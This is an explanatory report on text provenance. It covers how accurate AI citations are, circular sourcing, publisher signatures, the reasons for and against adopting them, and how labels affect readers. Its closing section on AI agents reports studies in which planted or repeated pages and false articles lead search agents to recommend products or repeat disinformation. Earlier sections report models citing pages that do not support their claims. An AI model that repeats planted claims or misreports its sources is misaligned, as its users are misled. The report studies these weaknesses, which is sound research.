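The following year, Zhang, Ives and Roth, in *What is Your Article Based On?*, tried to find the source articles themselves. They collected 1,765 fact checks from PolitiFact, each published with a list of its sources (9.8 on average). Their software had to recover each list from the main text of the fact check.

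First, a model selected the sentences most likely to contain important outside information. Searching for such a sentence directly tends to bring up popular articles on the same topic, so a second model predicted the source's website, title and date, and these were used as the search terms instead. For a sentence that mentioned a briefing by President Trump and the coronavirus task force on 29 March, the useful search terms were the White House, the name of the briefing and the date. Finally, a program chose among the results for all the sentences at once, favouring sources that resembled one another because writers tend to return to the same websites.

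Searching Google for the sentence itself recovered 6.7% of the listed sources from the first result and 15% from the first five. Using the guessed details, with five candidates per sentence, raised this to about 21%, or roughly two of the ten sources behind a typical fact check. When the team supplied the true website, title and date, the software still found only about 37%. Better guesses alone would not have solved the problem, because Google's first five results often did not include the right page.

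The language models in these experiments were far smaller than today's, and a current AI agent can run dozens of searches and read what it finds. More recent evidence comes from AI systems that search the web and cite sources for what they write.

### Whether AI citations support the sentence

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer et al., 2026) tested the citations in reports that 14 models wrote in response to research questions. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims.

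More searching made the citations worse. Raising the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant, so a reader who only glanced at them would not have noticed the problem.

Other studies report very different rates, largely because they measure different things. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, split chatbots' answers into single claims and looked for support for each one, whether or not the chatbot had cited a source for it. They used conversations donated by 613 people as well as controlled tests. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about facts that had changed after training, such as which club a footballer plays for, and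 counted only citations to pages that contradicted the answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives results from DRBench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks.

| Source of the figures | What they measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited claims that the linked page supports | 39–77% |
| DRBench | Cited claims that the linked page supports | 78–94% |
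| Amani and colleagues | All claims that the citation right after them supports | 30–46% |
| Walters and colleagues | Answers with a citation that contradicts them | 1.0–9.4% |

The first two rows measure nearly the same thing, and Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DRBench. The two studies tested different models, but Onweller and colleagues' strict grading probably also explains part of the gap. They counted a claim as unsupported if the cited page contradicted it, omitted it or left it uncertain. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it belonged only to the last one.

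Together, the figures suggest that AI systems seldom cite a page that contradicts their claim but quite often cite one that doesn't contain it. Suppose an AI system cites the newspaper's article for "The company laid off 400 workers". The article mentions the loss of 400 jobs but not layoffs, so the citation would fail Onweller and colleagues' test but pass Walters and colleagues' test.

Amani and colleagues also found that 14–53% of claims were supported only by pages that the system had found but not cited, so readers never got a link to the supporting source. Another 15–20% or more had no support in any page the system found.

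One reason for bad citations is that models often don't open the pages they cite. Walters and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, answered from search-result snippets alone in 54% of the cases where it searched. In one of these, it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal and cited the company's website, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. In controlled tests of Luna and several open models, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened.

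Errors also enter when a system combines sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research systems in which several AI agents pass notes to one another. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in about 1–15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, an agent that summarised all of a search's results together made mistakes in 62%. The main agent, which assembles the report, introduced about 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and most of those were citation errors rather than invented facts. The automatic grading matched human verdicts on only 76% of sentences, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between summarising one document and summarising many is large.

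### Many pages with one origin

Even if every citation supports its sentence, a reader can mistake copies for independent confirmation. Suppose the figure of 400 starts with even odds of being right, and each independent report triples those odds. Four independent reports would raise them to 3⁴ = 81 to 1, or about 99%. But if the newspaper, the rival site, the blog and the German translation all depend on one phone call, the odds rise only to 3 to 1, or 75%.

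In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether language models notice when pages that agree on a claim all trace back to one unreliable source. In one invented case, several pages say that a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204, but their citations all lead to an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. The researchers gave twelve models 100 such cases. Seven models presented the claim as established fact in 29–96% of cases, and the other five did so in 0–5%.

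The cautious models might just have reacted to the wording of the forum post. So in a second test, the team wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which. The table shows how often five of the models called the claim established.

| Model | Pages share one origin | Pages have two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 93% |
| o3 | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 50% |
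| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |

Only the first three of the twelve models changed their answers decisively because of the citations. Sonnet had looked excellent in the first test, but it had mostly relied on the origin's admission of weakness, which a confidently written newspaper article would not include.

A correct judgement can also get lost between steps. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it recognised 97 of the 100 weak origins. When it then answered from its own written summary without the pages, it presented 76 of the claims as established. Passing its judgement along in a separate field reduced that number to 3.

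These tests were easier than tracing claims on the web, because the models could see every citation. A real tool first has to work out which page copied which. Links and quotations show this directly, dates show which page came first, and similar wording helps when there is no link, but any of these clues can be missing or wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found no benchmark that checks every step from the claim to the citation, the passage, and the reliability of the source.

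### Where the trail to the plant breaks

The phone call is the most serious obstacle in the plant example. No search can find it, so the tool will name the newspaper as the origin. If the union official also called a local radio station, the tool would find two reports that neither cite nor resemble each other. It would probably count them as independent, although both depend on one person.

A paywall can move the apparent origin in the other direction, because if the tool can't open the newspaper's article, the earliest full statement it can read may be the blog's paraphrase. It may still find the newspaper's name on the rival site, but only if that site credits its quotation. Onweller and colleagues list paywalls, blocks on automated visitors, deleted pages and timeouts among the reasons links failed in their tests.

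If a newspaper deletes an article in June, a search in July will find only copies. A dead link on a blog would still show which page the blogger cited, but not what it contained. To see that, a tool for tracing claims needs a copy from a web archive.

Circular citation is harder to untangle. Suppose an online encyclopedia takes the figure of 400 from the blog. In June, a reporter at the newspaper copies it into an updated version of the March article, linking to the encyclopedia. The newspaper now cites the encyclopedia, which cites the blog, which cites the newspaper. A tool that treats each web address as one source will find a loop with no beginning. The loop disappears if the tool treats the March and June versions as separate statements, but this requires a saved copy of the March version.

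Dates are often unreliable too. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google and DuckDuckGo for pages from before a chosen date. They retrieved more than 73,000 pages, and about a third contained information from after that date. For dates in 2021 and 2022, the share was over 46%, probably because older pages have had more time to change.

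Some publishers had updated the page without changing its date. A missile database first published in 2017 included launches from 2023. In other cases the article was old, but a sidebar contained new headlines. Some pages displayed a wrong date. One page marked "last updated" in 2020 mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a similar case, an article dated January 2024 with news of that October's Nobel Peace Prize.

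The blogger could cause the same error by accident. Suppose the blogger published a post in February about rumours of a closure, then added the figure of 400 at the end in April. A tool that reads only the date at the top will date the figure to February, a month before the newspaper had it.

### What an inferred source proves

A signature on the plant article shows that someone with the newspaper's key signed those exact words. An inferred connection shows only that one text probably came from another, and how probable this is depends on the clues. If the rival site has the same eleven words and a link to the article, its text almost certainly came from the article. A paraphrase without a link is much weaker evidence, because both writers may have used the same press release.

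Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of a common source than shared facts are. If the payroll shows 340 jobs but the newspaper and the blog both report 400, the blog probably copied the newspaper or relied on the same union official. If both had reported 340, each writer might have checked the payroll.

A passage can also support a claim without being its source. Zhang and colleagues distinguish fact-checking, which looks for any evidence, from provenance, which looks for the pages the author used. A language model can write a sentence from memory and then find and cite a page that fits it. Walters and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which up to 57% of one open model's citations were of this kind. Such a citation may help a reader check the claim, but it misrepresents where the claim came from.

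Someone could forge an inferred link without a secret key, for example by backdating a page and adding links to it to pass off a rumour as old news. But inference covers the many texts that nobody signed, and anyone can repeat the search and dispute the result. Inference and signing also work well together. If the newspaper signs and timestamps its article, the signature establishes what the newspaper published and the timestamp reliably shows the latest date the article could have been written, so the tool only has to infer the connection to the blog.

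### A public index of claims and links

Tracing the same claim again for every reader would be wasteful. *Design Sketches*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes storing the results in public databases. Software would split documents into claims, follow their citations and estimate the probability of links that the author left out. It would then calculate a reliability score for each source, allowing for circular citations and known conflicts of interest. A reader who pointed at a claim would see a tree of its sources or a short explanation of why it seems reliable or contested.

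Users could endorse or object to each link separately. One person might endorse the link between the AI summary and the newspaper's article as evidence of the closure, while another might object that the article does not support "laid off". Neither would have to take a position on how many jobs the plant lost. Links seem a good place to invite objections, because people who disagree about the claim can still agree on what the article contains. Forethought considers provenance largely objective and credibility much more subjective.

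Forethought sees no obvious technical barrier but warns that errors could accumulate and that covering everything would cost too much. If each inferred link is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all four links in a chain are right only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. The index could start with one large collection, such as Wikipedia. AI answers that gave no sources would count as weak sources, which might encourage AI companies to make their answers easier to check.

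*A Full Epistemic Stack*, by staff of the Future of Life Foundation writing in a personal capacity, proposes a similar shared graph of claims and evidence. It describes nanopublications as a promising model and suggests that language models could do much of the clerical work. The main difference is that each application would have its own rules for which sources and endorsements to trust, instead of using one reliability score built into the graph. That would limit the power of whoever ran the graph, but readers using different applications could get different verdicts on the same claim.

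An open index would also attract people who deliberately leave out sources or add false ones. The proposal suggests two remedies. Institutions similar to public libraries could each maintain part of the index and accept public criticism, or anyone could contribute and applications could filter the entries by who had endorsed them. Neither remedy has been tested at scale, and the second would need a way to stop one person from endorsing a link under many names.

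### Recording the source while writing

An AI system's log shows which pages it opened before it wrote an answer. Once the answer circulates without that log, readers have to reconstruct the connection between the answer and its sources. Two protocols proposed in 2026 would instead save a checkable record of that connection when the system writes the answer.

*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) is a protocol named after the term in classical Indian philosophy for a means of gaining valid knowledge. It extends two existing standards for communication between AI agents and the tools they use. An agent attaches a record to each important claim and labels it as one of four types, each with its own check.

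| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The payroll lists 340 lost jobs | Fetch the payroll record and compare the number |
| Citation | The newspaper reported the loss of 400 jobs | Fetch the article and compare the quotation |
| Inference | The town lost 400 jobs, because the plant was there | Repeat the reasoning from the recorded premises |
| Analogy | This closure resembles one in 2019 | Calculate the similarity again |

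A check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". For a citation, the record contains the page's address, the exact passage, the time of retrieval and a hash of the page. The checking software must reject the citation if the page no longer matches the hash, so a new advert on the page could cause a rejection unless the software checks a saved copy.

The first two checks need no judgement by an AI. Checking whether "laid off" follows from the newspaper's sentence requires inference, and a language model may give a different answer each time it checks. The analogy check has a gap, because if the agent records no similarity score, the result is "verified" as long as the software can calculate any score.

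Kadaboina acknowledges that the protocol can't stop someone from inventing a source on a website they control and doesn't establish whether the agent's judgement is right.

The second protocol, PAC-2026, concerns the moment of publication. Tiltack and colleagues call it "silent epistemic promotion" when a claim looks better supported or more fully approved than its records justify. This can happen even when every record is authentic, because the evidence, the approval and the published page may refer to different versions.

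PAC-2026 sets six requirements. The record must cover:

- the evidence
- the analysis and its outputs
- what the publisher measured and what it did not
- a person's approval of the exact version
- the match between that version and what readers see
- later corrections and other changes of status.

Each check ends in a pass with supporting evidence, a specific counterexample, or a statement of what the software could not verify. Strong evidence cannot make up for a missing approval. The publisher gets a permit only if all six checks pass, and can use it once, for that version. If an AI tool changed "with the loss of 400 jobs" to "after laying off 400 workers" after the editor had approved the text, the newspaper would need a new permit.

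The team calls these records falsifiable because an outsider can reconstruct the basis for publication and challenge it, not because the protocol tests whether the claim is true. The evidence so far is mostly formal. The team checked about 110,000 possible states of simplified models of the protocol and found none that broke its rules, while 76 deliberately unsafe set-ups failed as expected. The protocol still needs an independent implementation and tests in real publishing.

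Even a perfect record is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Tiltack and colleagues cite a separate study in which a checker already in use accepted 291 of 302 answers labelled unsupported. If the newspaper's checker made the same mistake with "laid off" and the editor missed it, PAC-2026 would issue a valid permit for the unsupported sentence.

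## Who would adopt provenance for text, and why

Every system for tracing text requires extra work from somebody, and much of the benefit goes to somebody else. If the local newspaper signs its plant article, it pays for the certificate, but the signature mainly helps people who later come across a doubtful copy. Email signing overcame this problem because the big mailbox companies rewarded senders for it and then required it for delivery. Nobody has offered publishers a similar incentive to sign articles.

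### News publishers

The IPTC's list of verified news publishers began in 2024 with the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada as trial participants. The IPTC has since added the German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions, Ireland's RTÉ, and the news agencies AFP and NTB. None of the eight is a newspaper, though more publishers were joining.

IPTC's *Certificate lists for the Verified News Publishers programme* describes the publishers' signed content as video and still images. In a guide for newsrooms, the IPTC (2026) reports that France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast as a single video file. The guide lists text among the media the standard supports, but none of its examples of current use is a publisher that signs articles. IPTC members have shown some interest in provenance for text. At a meeting in autumn 2026, they discussed whether a newsroom could trace a quote back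 to its source with cryptographic proof.

A certificate has a modest cost of hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year, according to the IPTC's guide. A local newspaper that pays €1,000 and publishes 2,000 articles a year spends 50 cents per article, and ten extra subscriptions at €100 would cover the fee.

Most of the cost comes from fitting signing into the newsroom's production system. C2PA's signature now identifies only the software that made the manifest, so a publisher has to add a second signature, called an identity assertion, to put its name to the content. The IPTC lists seven commercial products that can sign for newsrooms, and knows of only one with built-in support for the method it recommends. Video production chains add a further obstacle. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026) describes older tools that delete metadata when a file arrives, and conversions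 after which the file no longer matches its hash.

Text should be easier to sign, because a publishing system produces an article's final wording at one moment and can sign it then. Software that signs WordPress posts on publication already exists. Hardly any readers would see the signature, though, which explains better than cost alone why newspapers leave their articles unsigned. According to the IPTC, readers normally need a browser plug-in to see content credentials. If one reader in a thousand has it, only 50 of an article's 50,000 readers can see that it is signed.

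### Whether payment is a stronger motive than trust

Publishers have moved much faster where AI companies might owe them money. In February 2026 the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News founded a coalition called SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights). It had more than 20 other members by June (Tobitt, 2026, *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content*) and over 80 members in more than 20 countries by October, including the New York Times and AFP (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). The IPTC's list had taken longer to reach eight. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since joining a coalition is easier than rebuilding a production system, but several of the newspapers in SPUR could easily afford a certificate.

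The financial motive is also more urgent. Stanciuc reports that Google sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. People who read an AI answer instead of the article see neither the newspaper's advertisements nor its subscription offer.

SPUR's first standard, published in October 2026, gives AI companies a common way to record each time their systems retrieve an article, use it in an answer, cite it or show it to a user. The records go to the publisher. News Machines explains that an AI company can already measure which articles it fetches, while the publisher has to set a price without seeing those figures. SPUR co-founder David Buttle, who had worked on the Financial Times' deal with OpenAI, said such early agreements were not built around usage data.

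The record might show that a chatbot retrieved the plant article 900 times in April and cited it 300 times. But the record goes to the newspaper's accounts department, so a reader of the AI summary gets nothing from it. The newspaper also has to trust the AI company's count.

So payment is the stronger motive, but it mostly favours private logs, because a signature on an article would not show the newspaper that a chatbot had used it. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* describes one company's attempt to connect signatures with payment. Encypher offers to put an invisible cryptographic mark in every sentence so that publishers can prove where copied text came from. This could work against a site that copies articles whole, but a model that rewrites "with the loss of 400 jobs" as "laid off 400 workers" does not reproduce the mark.

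Payment is also far from certain. *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that companies can get articles quickly with free credits from scraping services, whereas negotiating permission takes much longer. The US Justice Department has argued in one case that training AI on publishers' work can be fair use. If the courts agree, AI companies will have less reason to pay for training data, and their main concern will be new articles that their systems look up.

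### Public bodies and scientific journals

Some public bodies have signed text for over a decade. Since July 2013 the electronic edition of the Official Journal of the European Union has been the legally binding one, and it carries an electronic signature. The US Government Publishing Office began signing PDF files of federal documents in 2008. Both publish texts whose exact wording has legal force, so their readers need a signature that fails when one character changes.

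Organizations whose announcements move markets would also benefit. On 9 January 2024 a hacker took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and announced that the agency had approved Bitcoin funds. The price of Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 before the agency corrected the post. The claim was false when it was posted, though the agency approved the funds the next day. If the agency had routinely signed its announcements with a key kept away from the account, trading software could have ignored the hacker's unsigned post. Signing a few dozen announcements a year would cost very little.

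Scientific journals have a fixed final version to sign, usually a PDF, and large publishers could add signatures to thousands of journals at once. Fraudsters clone journals' websites to collect fees from authors, and a missing signature would help expose the clones. But the gain would be narrow. Most journals already register a permanent identifier, a DOI, for each article, and a reader who follows it reaches the publisher's own copy. Journals worry more about invented data, which a signature wouldn't detect. The signature would also remain valid after a retraction, so readers would still need to check the article's current status.

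### Platforms, AI companies and individual writers

For a platform, the main drawbacks of showing provenance are the space it takes up and the complaints when it is wrong. The IPTC argues that credentials would help platforms label AI content, show readers who published something and reduce moderation work. Platforms have mostly used them to label AI content. TikTok labels uploads as AI-generated when their credentials mark them as such. LinkedIn shows a pin on signed images and videos, but it removes the credential from the image it displays, so a reader can't check it with another tool. Platforms have a worse record with text, as Google showed when it withdrew fact-check labels. Angela Pacienza, executive editor of The Globe and Mail, told publishers at an IPTC summit in April 2026, "Big tech is not going to help us" (IPTC).

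AI companies mark text because EU law requires it. Signing the metadata of a generated file costs them little, and the EU's Code of Practice also commits its signatories to keep existing metadata markings, where feasible, on material that users put into their systems (IPTC). Reporting to publishers could cost them more, because each record could lead to a bill. SPUR has invited major technology firms to join an advisory board, so it is still seeking their cooperation.

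Individual writers use signatures when a service adds them automatically. Gmail and Bluesky sign for millions of people who have never seen a cryptographic key. OpenPGP, which requires people to manage their own keys, has existed since the 1990s but is still used mainly by specialists. A blogger might want a signature to protect against impersonation, but it would not prove that a person, rather than a chatbot, wrote the post.

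### Why it is hard to go first

Signing is worth little until someone checks, and checking is worth little until many publishers sign. The second half of this problem can be put in numbers. Suppose that 1% of the articles circulating under newspapers' names are forgeries, that forgers can't sign, and that newspapers sign a share f of the genuine ones. A missing signature then multiplies the odds of forgery by

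1 / (1 − f).

| Genuine articles with a signature | Odds of forgery multiplied by | Chance that an unsigned article is forged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1% |
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 95% | 20 | 17% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% |

If only 2% of honest publishers signed their articles, a browser that warned about unsigned articles would be wrong 99 times out of 100, and readers would soon ignore it. Even if 95% signed, five out of six warnings would be about honest publishers. Browser makers therefore have no reason to add the warning, and without it, publishers have little reason to sign.

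A valid signature does not depend on f in this way. The first newspaper to sign can prove the origin of its own article even if no other newspaper signs. This helps only when someone disputes the origin, which is rare for a local news story and common for leaked emails. That is probably why signatures on text have become common in law and email before journalism.

### How HTTPS spread

Website encryption had a similar problem, which was largely solved in about five years. In August 2014 Google began ranking HTTPS pages slightly higher in its search results. In December 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began offering free certificates that software could request and renew automatically. Chrome then introduced warnings in stages. The shares below are rounded from figures that Let's Encrypt publishes on Firefox users' page loads.

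| Date | Change | Page loads over HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt opens to the public | 40% |
| January 2017 | Chrome marks unencrypted pages that ask for passwords or card numbers "Not secure" | 50% |
| July 2018 | Chrome marks all unencrypted pages "Not secure" | 70% |
| February 2020 | Let's Encrypt issues its billionth certificate | 81% |

The order of the three measures matters. Chrome put a warning on every unencrypted page only after most page loads were encrypted, so the warning had become informative and affected a minority of sites. The ranking bonus was small, and Google initially said that it affected fewer than 1% of searches. The effects of the three measures are hard to separate because large sites such as Wikipedia were also switching for their own reasons.

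The comparison with HTTPS makes provenance for text look easier to adopt than it is, for two reasons. Browsers had been able to check HTTPS since the 1990s, so when a site switched in 2015, every reader already had a browser that could check it. No major browser checks a signature on an article. HTTPS also immediately protected the passwords of a site's customers, even if no other site used it, whereas signing the plant article protects nothing on the day of publication.

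Free website certificates are the part that a provenance system for text could copy most directly. Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the domain, which takes seconds and requires no company documents. Other authorities sold more expensive certificates that confirmed a company's legal name, which browsers used to display beside the address. Chrome and Firefox moved the name out of the address bar in 2019, after research suggested that people rarely noticed it. A text signature tied to a newspaper's domain would be nearly free, and DKIM and Bluesky's usernames already rely on control of a domain. The IPTC's scheme is closer to the more expensive certificates.

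### What labels do to readers' beliefs

The largest experiment on content credentials in news, reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026), tested pictures. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each preview had a headline, an introduction and an image, with one of three labels or none. The table gives the average change for each label compared with no label, on scales from 1 to 7.

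| Label under the image | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the image's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Source, date and place | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full details, including checks and edits | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

Half a point is a respectable effect, since the gap in trust between outlets such as the BBC and outlets such as The Sun was about one point. Less trusted outlets gained slightly more from the labels, by about 0.05 points for each step up in detail. Among Americans, the logo alone made no difference.

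Participants did not check any signatures, so these gains came from the label's appearance. The researchers wrote some of the missing details themselves and used the same placeholder text for the edits. A forger who drew a convincing label would presumably have gained the same half point, which is a reason to have the browser, not the web page, draw the label.

An earlier experiment with 595 people, *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), added provenance information to pictures and videos in a mock social media feed. The information helped people doubt deceptive items, but incomplete or invalid credentials also led some people to disbelieve honest items. This risk is serious for text because a harmless change of quotation marks is enough to invalidate a credential.

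Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the effect of labeling headlines as AI-generated on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "False". Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the labeled headlines entirely without human supervision.

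Labels may have no effect on longer text. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy and either told them that an AI or a human expert had written it or didn't name an author. The arguments shifted opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who was given a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how persuasive or accurate people found the text. The two studies may disagree because readers can judge an argument on its content, whereas a headline gives them little to judge except the label.

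Results from working newsrooms are mixed too. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* draws on surveys and two controlled tests with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. Many of the people who read the disclosures were already uneasy about AI.

Labelling some items can also change how people see the rest. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines but not others. Without any warnings, people said they would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. With warnings, the figure fell to 16.1% for the marked ones and rose to 36.2% for the unmarked ones, apparently because people took the absence of a warning as approval. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as true, the effect on unmarked headlines disappeared and reversed slightly.

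The EU's visible AI label resembles the first arrangement, so a false story written by a person might gain a little credibility from having no label. Signatures resemble the added "true" marks, so they should make unsigned text seem less credible. Both predictions are extrapolations from fact-check labels, which tell readers about accuracy, and a label about origin might have a weaker effect.

### Anonymous writers and small publishers

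Groups that defend privacy and human rights object that provenance can expose people. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and she enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the software could reveal her identity.

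A source can leave out a document's hidden credentials by retyping it, which isn't possible with footage. Copying and pasting is less safe. If the closure memo came from software that hides credentials in invisible characters, an employee who pasted the whole memo into a message could also paste in a record of the software and the account that produced it, and would see nothing unusual.

The IPTC's answer is "clean slate stamping", in which the newsroom deletes every credential from the material it receives, then signs the published version with its own certificate, adding only what it is willing to vouch for. C2PA also has a method for redacting single details, but the IPTC says few tools implement it well. Clean slate stamping hides the source from readers, but not from someone who intercepts the file on its way to the newsroom. It also ends the chain of evidence at the newspaper, so readers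 would see no more of the union official's phone call than they do now.

Writers without a newsroom could use a pseudonymous key. A blogger in a dangerous country would generate a key pair, publish the public key under a pen name and sign every post. Readers could check that the person who wrote today's post also wrote the reliable ones last year, without learning who that person is. But because the key links the posts, one careless post can identify the author of all of them. A blogger who loses the key or has to abandon it also loses the reputation attached to it.

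A ring signature, which Rivest, Shamir and Tauman proposed in 2001, hides which member of a group signed a statement. If 50 union officials have public keys, one of them can sign the figure of 400 and prove that one of the 50 signed it without revealing which. The other 49 don't have to cooperate or even know. The method works only if everyone in the group already has a key, which is seldom true outside the technology industry.

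The second objection is that small publishers will be shut out. To join the IPTC's list, a publisher must name a registered legal entity, and the IPTC concedes that its requirements are "potentially restrictive" while the programme is young. A freelance reporter may have no company, and a newsroom in exile may be unable to register one in the country it covers. The cost of a certificate is negligible for a national broadcaster but could be a noticeable expense for a village news site.

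Exclusion from signing does little harm as long as nobody expects signatures. In its guide, the IPTC says it would like missing credentials to become a sign that content may not be trustworthy. Even if 95% of genuine articles were signed, most unsigned articles would still be honest, and they would come largely from publishers who could not get a certificate. Young and colleagues ask the industry to study how to display provenance without discrediting authentic material that lacks it. Free signatures tied to a domain would solve most of the problem for small publishers, though a person who can't safely register a domain would still need a pseudonymous key.

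### Which texts will probably be signed first

The estimates below give the chance that, by the end of 2031, at least half of new texts of each kind in Europe and North America will carry a signature that outsiders can check. They are judgements based on who benefits from signatures, who checks them and who already signs.

| Kind of text | Chance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletters and other bulk email | 95% | Mailbox companies already require it, though later checks need a saved key |
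| Laws and official gazettes | 85% | The exact wording has legal force, and large publishers already sign |
| AI-written PDF and Office files | 50% | The EU's Code asks for signed metadata, but many small providers have not joined |
| Central bank decisions and company results | 45% | A forgery can move markets within minutes |
| News agency reports sent to clients | 30% | Agencies have certificates, and a few hundred clients could agree to check |
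| Scientific articles | 25% | A few large publishers could decide it, but DOIs meet most of the need |
| Newspaper articles on the web | 15% | Cheap to sign, but almost nobody checks |
| Personal blogs | 5% | Writers sign only when their host does it for them |
| Single claims | 2% | Each one needs an author's attention |

The figure for newspaper articles depends most on other people's decisions. If Chrome, Google Search or a widely used AI assistant began to check signatures and favour signed articles, the figure would rise to perhaps 60%. Most newspapers use one of a few publishing systems, so an update could switch signing on for thousands of them at once.

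## How AI agents should treat claims they cannot trace

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to search, read and act for a user. Today, almost every page an agent finds about the plant closure is unsigned, so it has to judge the pages by other features. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models relied heavily on the kind of source, the number of pages that agreed and a professional style, all of which an attacker can fake.

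### What sways a model when sources disagree

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much a source's identity affects which of two conflicting claims 13 open-weight models choose. They wrote pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The tables in each pair disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each answer, then named an invented source above each table and recorded the change. The overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

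That ranking is a reasonable first guess, but repetition overturned it. When one social media user's table appeared twice, the models favoured it over the government's, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. When two users shared a single table, creating a real majority without repeated text, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded more to repeated text than to a second source. Telling them to disregard repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. For one small model, extra training combined with a prompt about credibility removed up to 79% of the effect.

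Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to answer without reasoning first. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models as search agents. They inserted pages promoting a particular product or service into real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the planted product, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 31.4% of cases. Repeating the same page barely changed how often Gemini 3 Flash recommended the product, but adding pages that looked like separate sources raised the rate from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three.

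*The Synthetic Web* (2026) reports that a single plausible false article at the top of the search results caused the accuracy of six leading models to collapse. The models hardly searched further, although truthful pages were available. Chen and colleagues found that a page's position made no significant difference to Gemini 3 Flash, so the false article's plausibility may have mattered more than its position.

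Models also give undeserved weight to claims written in a professional style. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some versions, one source described a sensible method but gave an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. A real interval would be more than 50 times as wide. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they spotted the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, however, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but then estimated 52–55%, close to that source's 49% and far from the others' 82%.

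Pradhan and Goley conclude that telling models to check the statistics only makes them discount everything. Their figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are a little more encouraging, because a checklist of the exact flaws lowered the weight it gave to impossible statistics more than the weight it gave to valid ones. The reductions were 0.39 and 0.18, on a scale where 1 means relying entirely on the source. But the model still gave less weight to good evidence, and someone had to know the flaws in advance to write the checklist.

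### Audits of planted claims

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard believes the network is meant to influence chatbots more than human readers.

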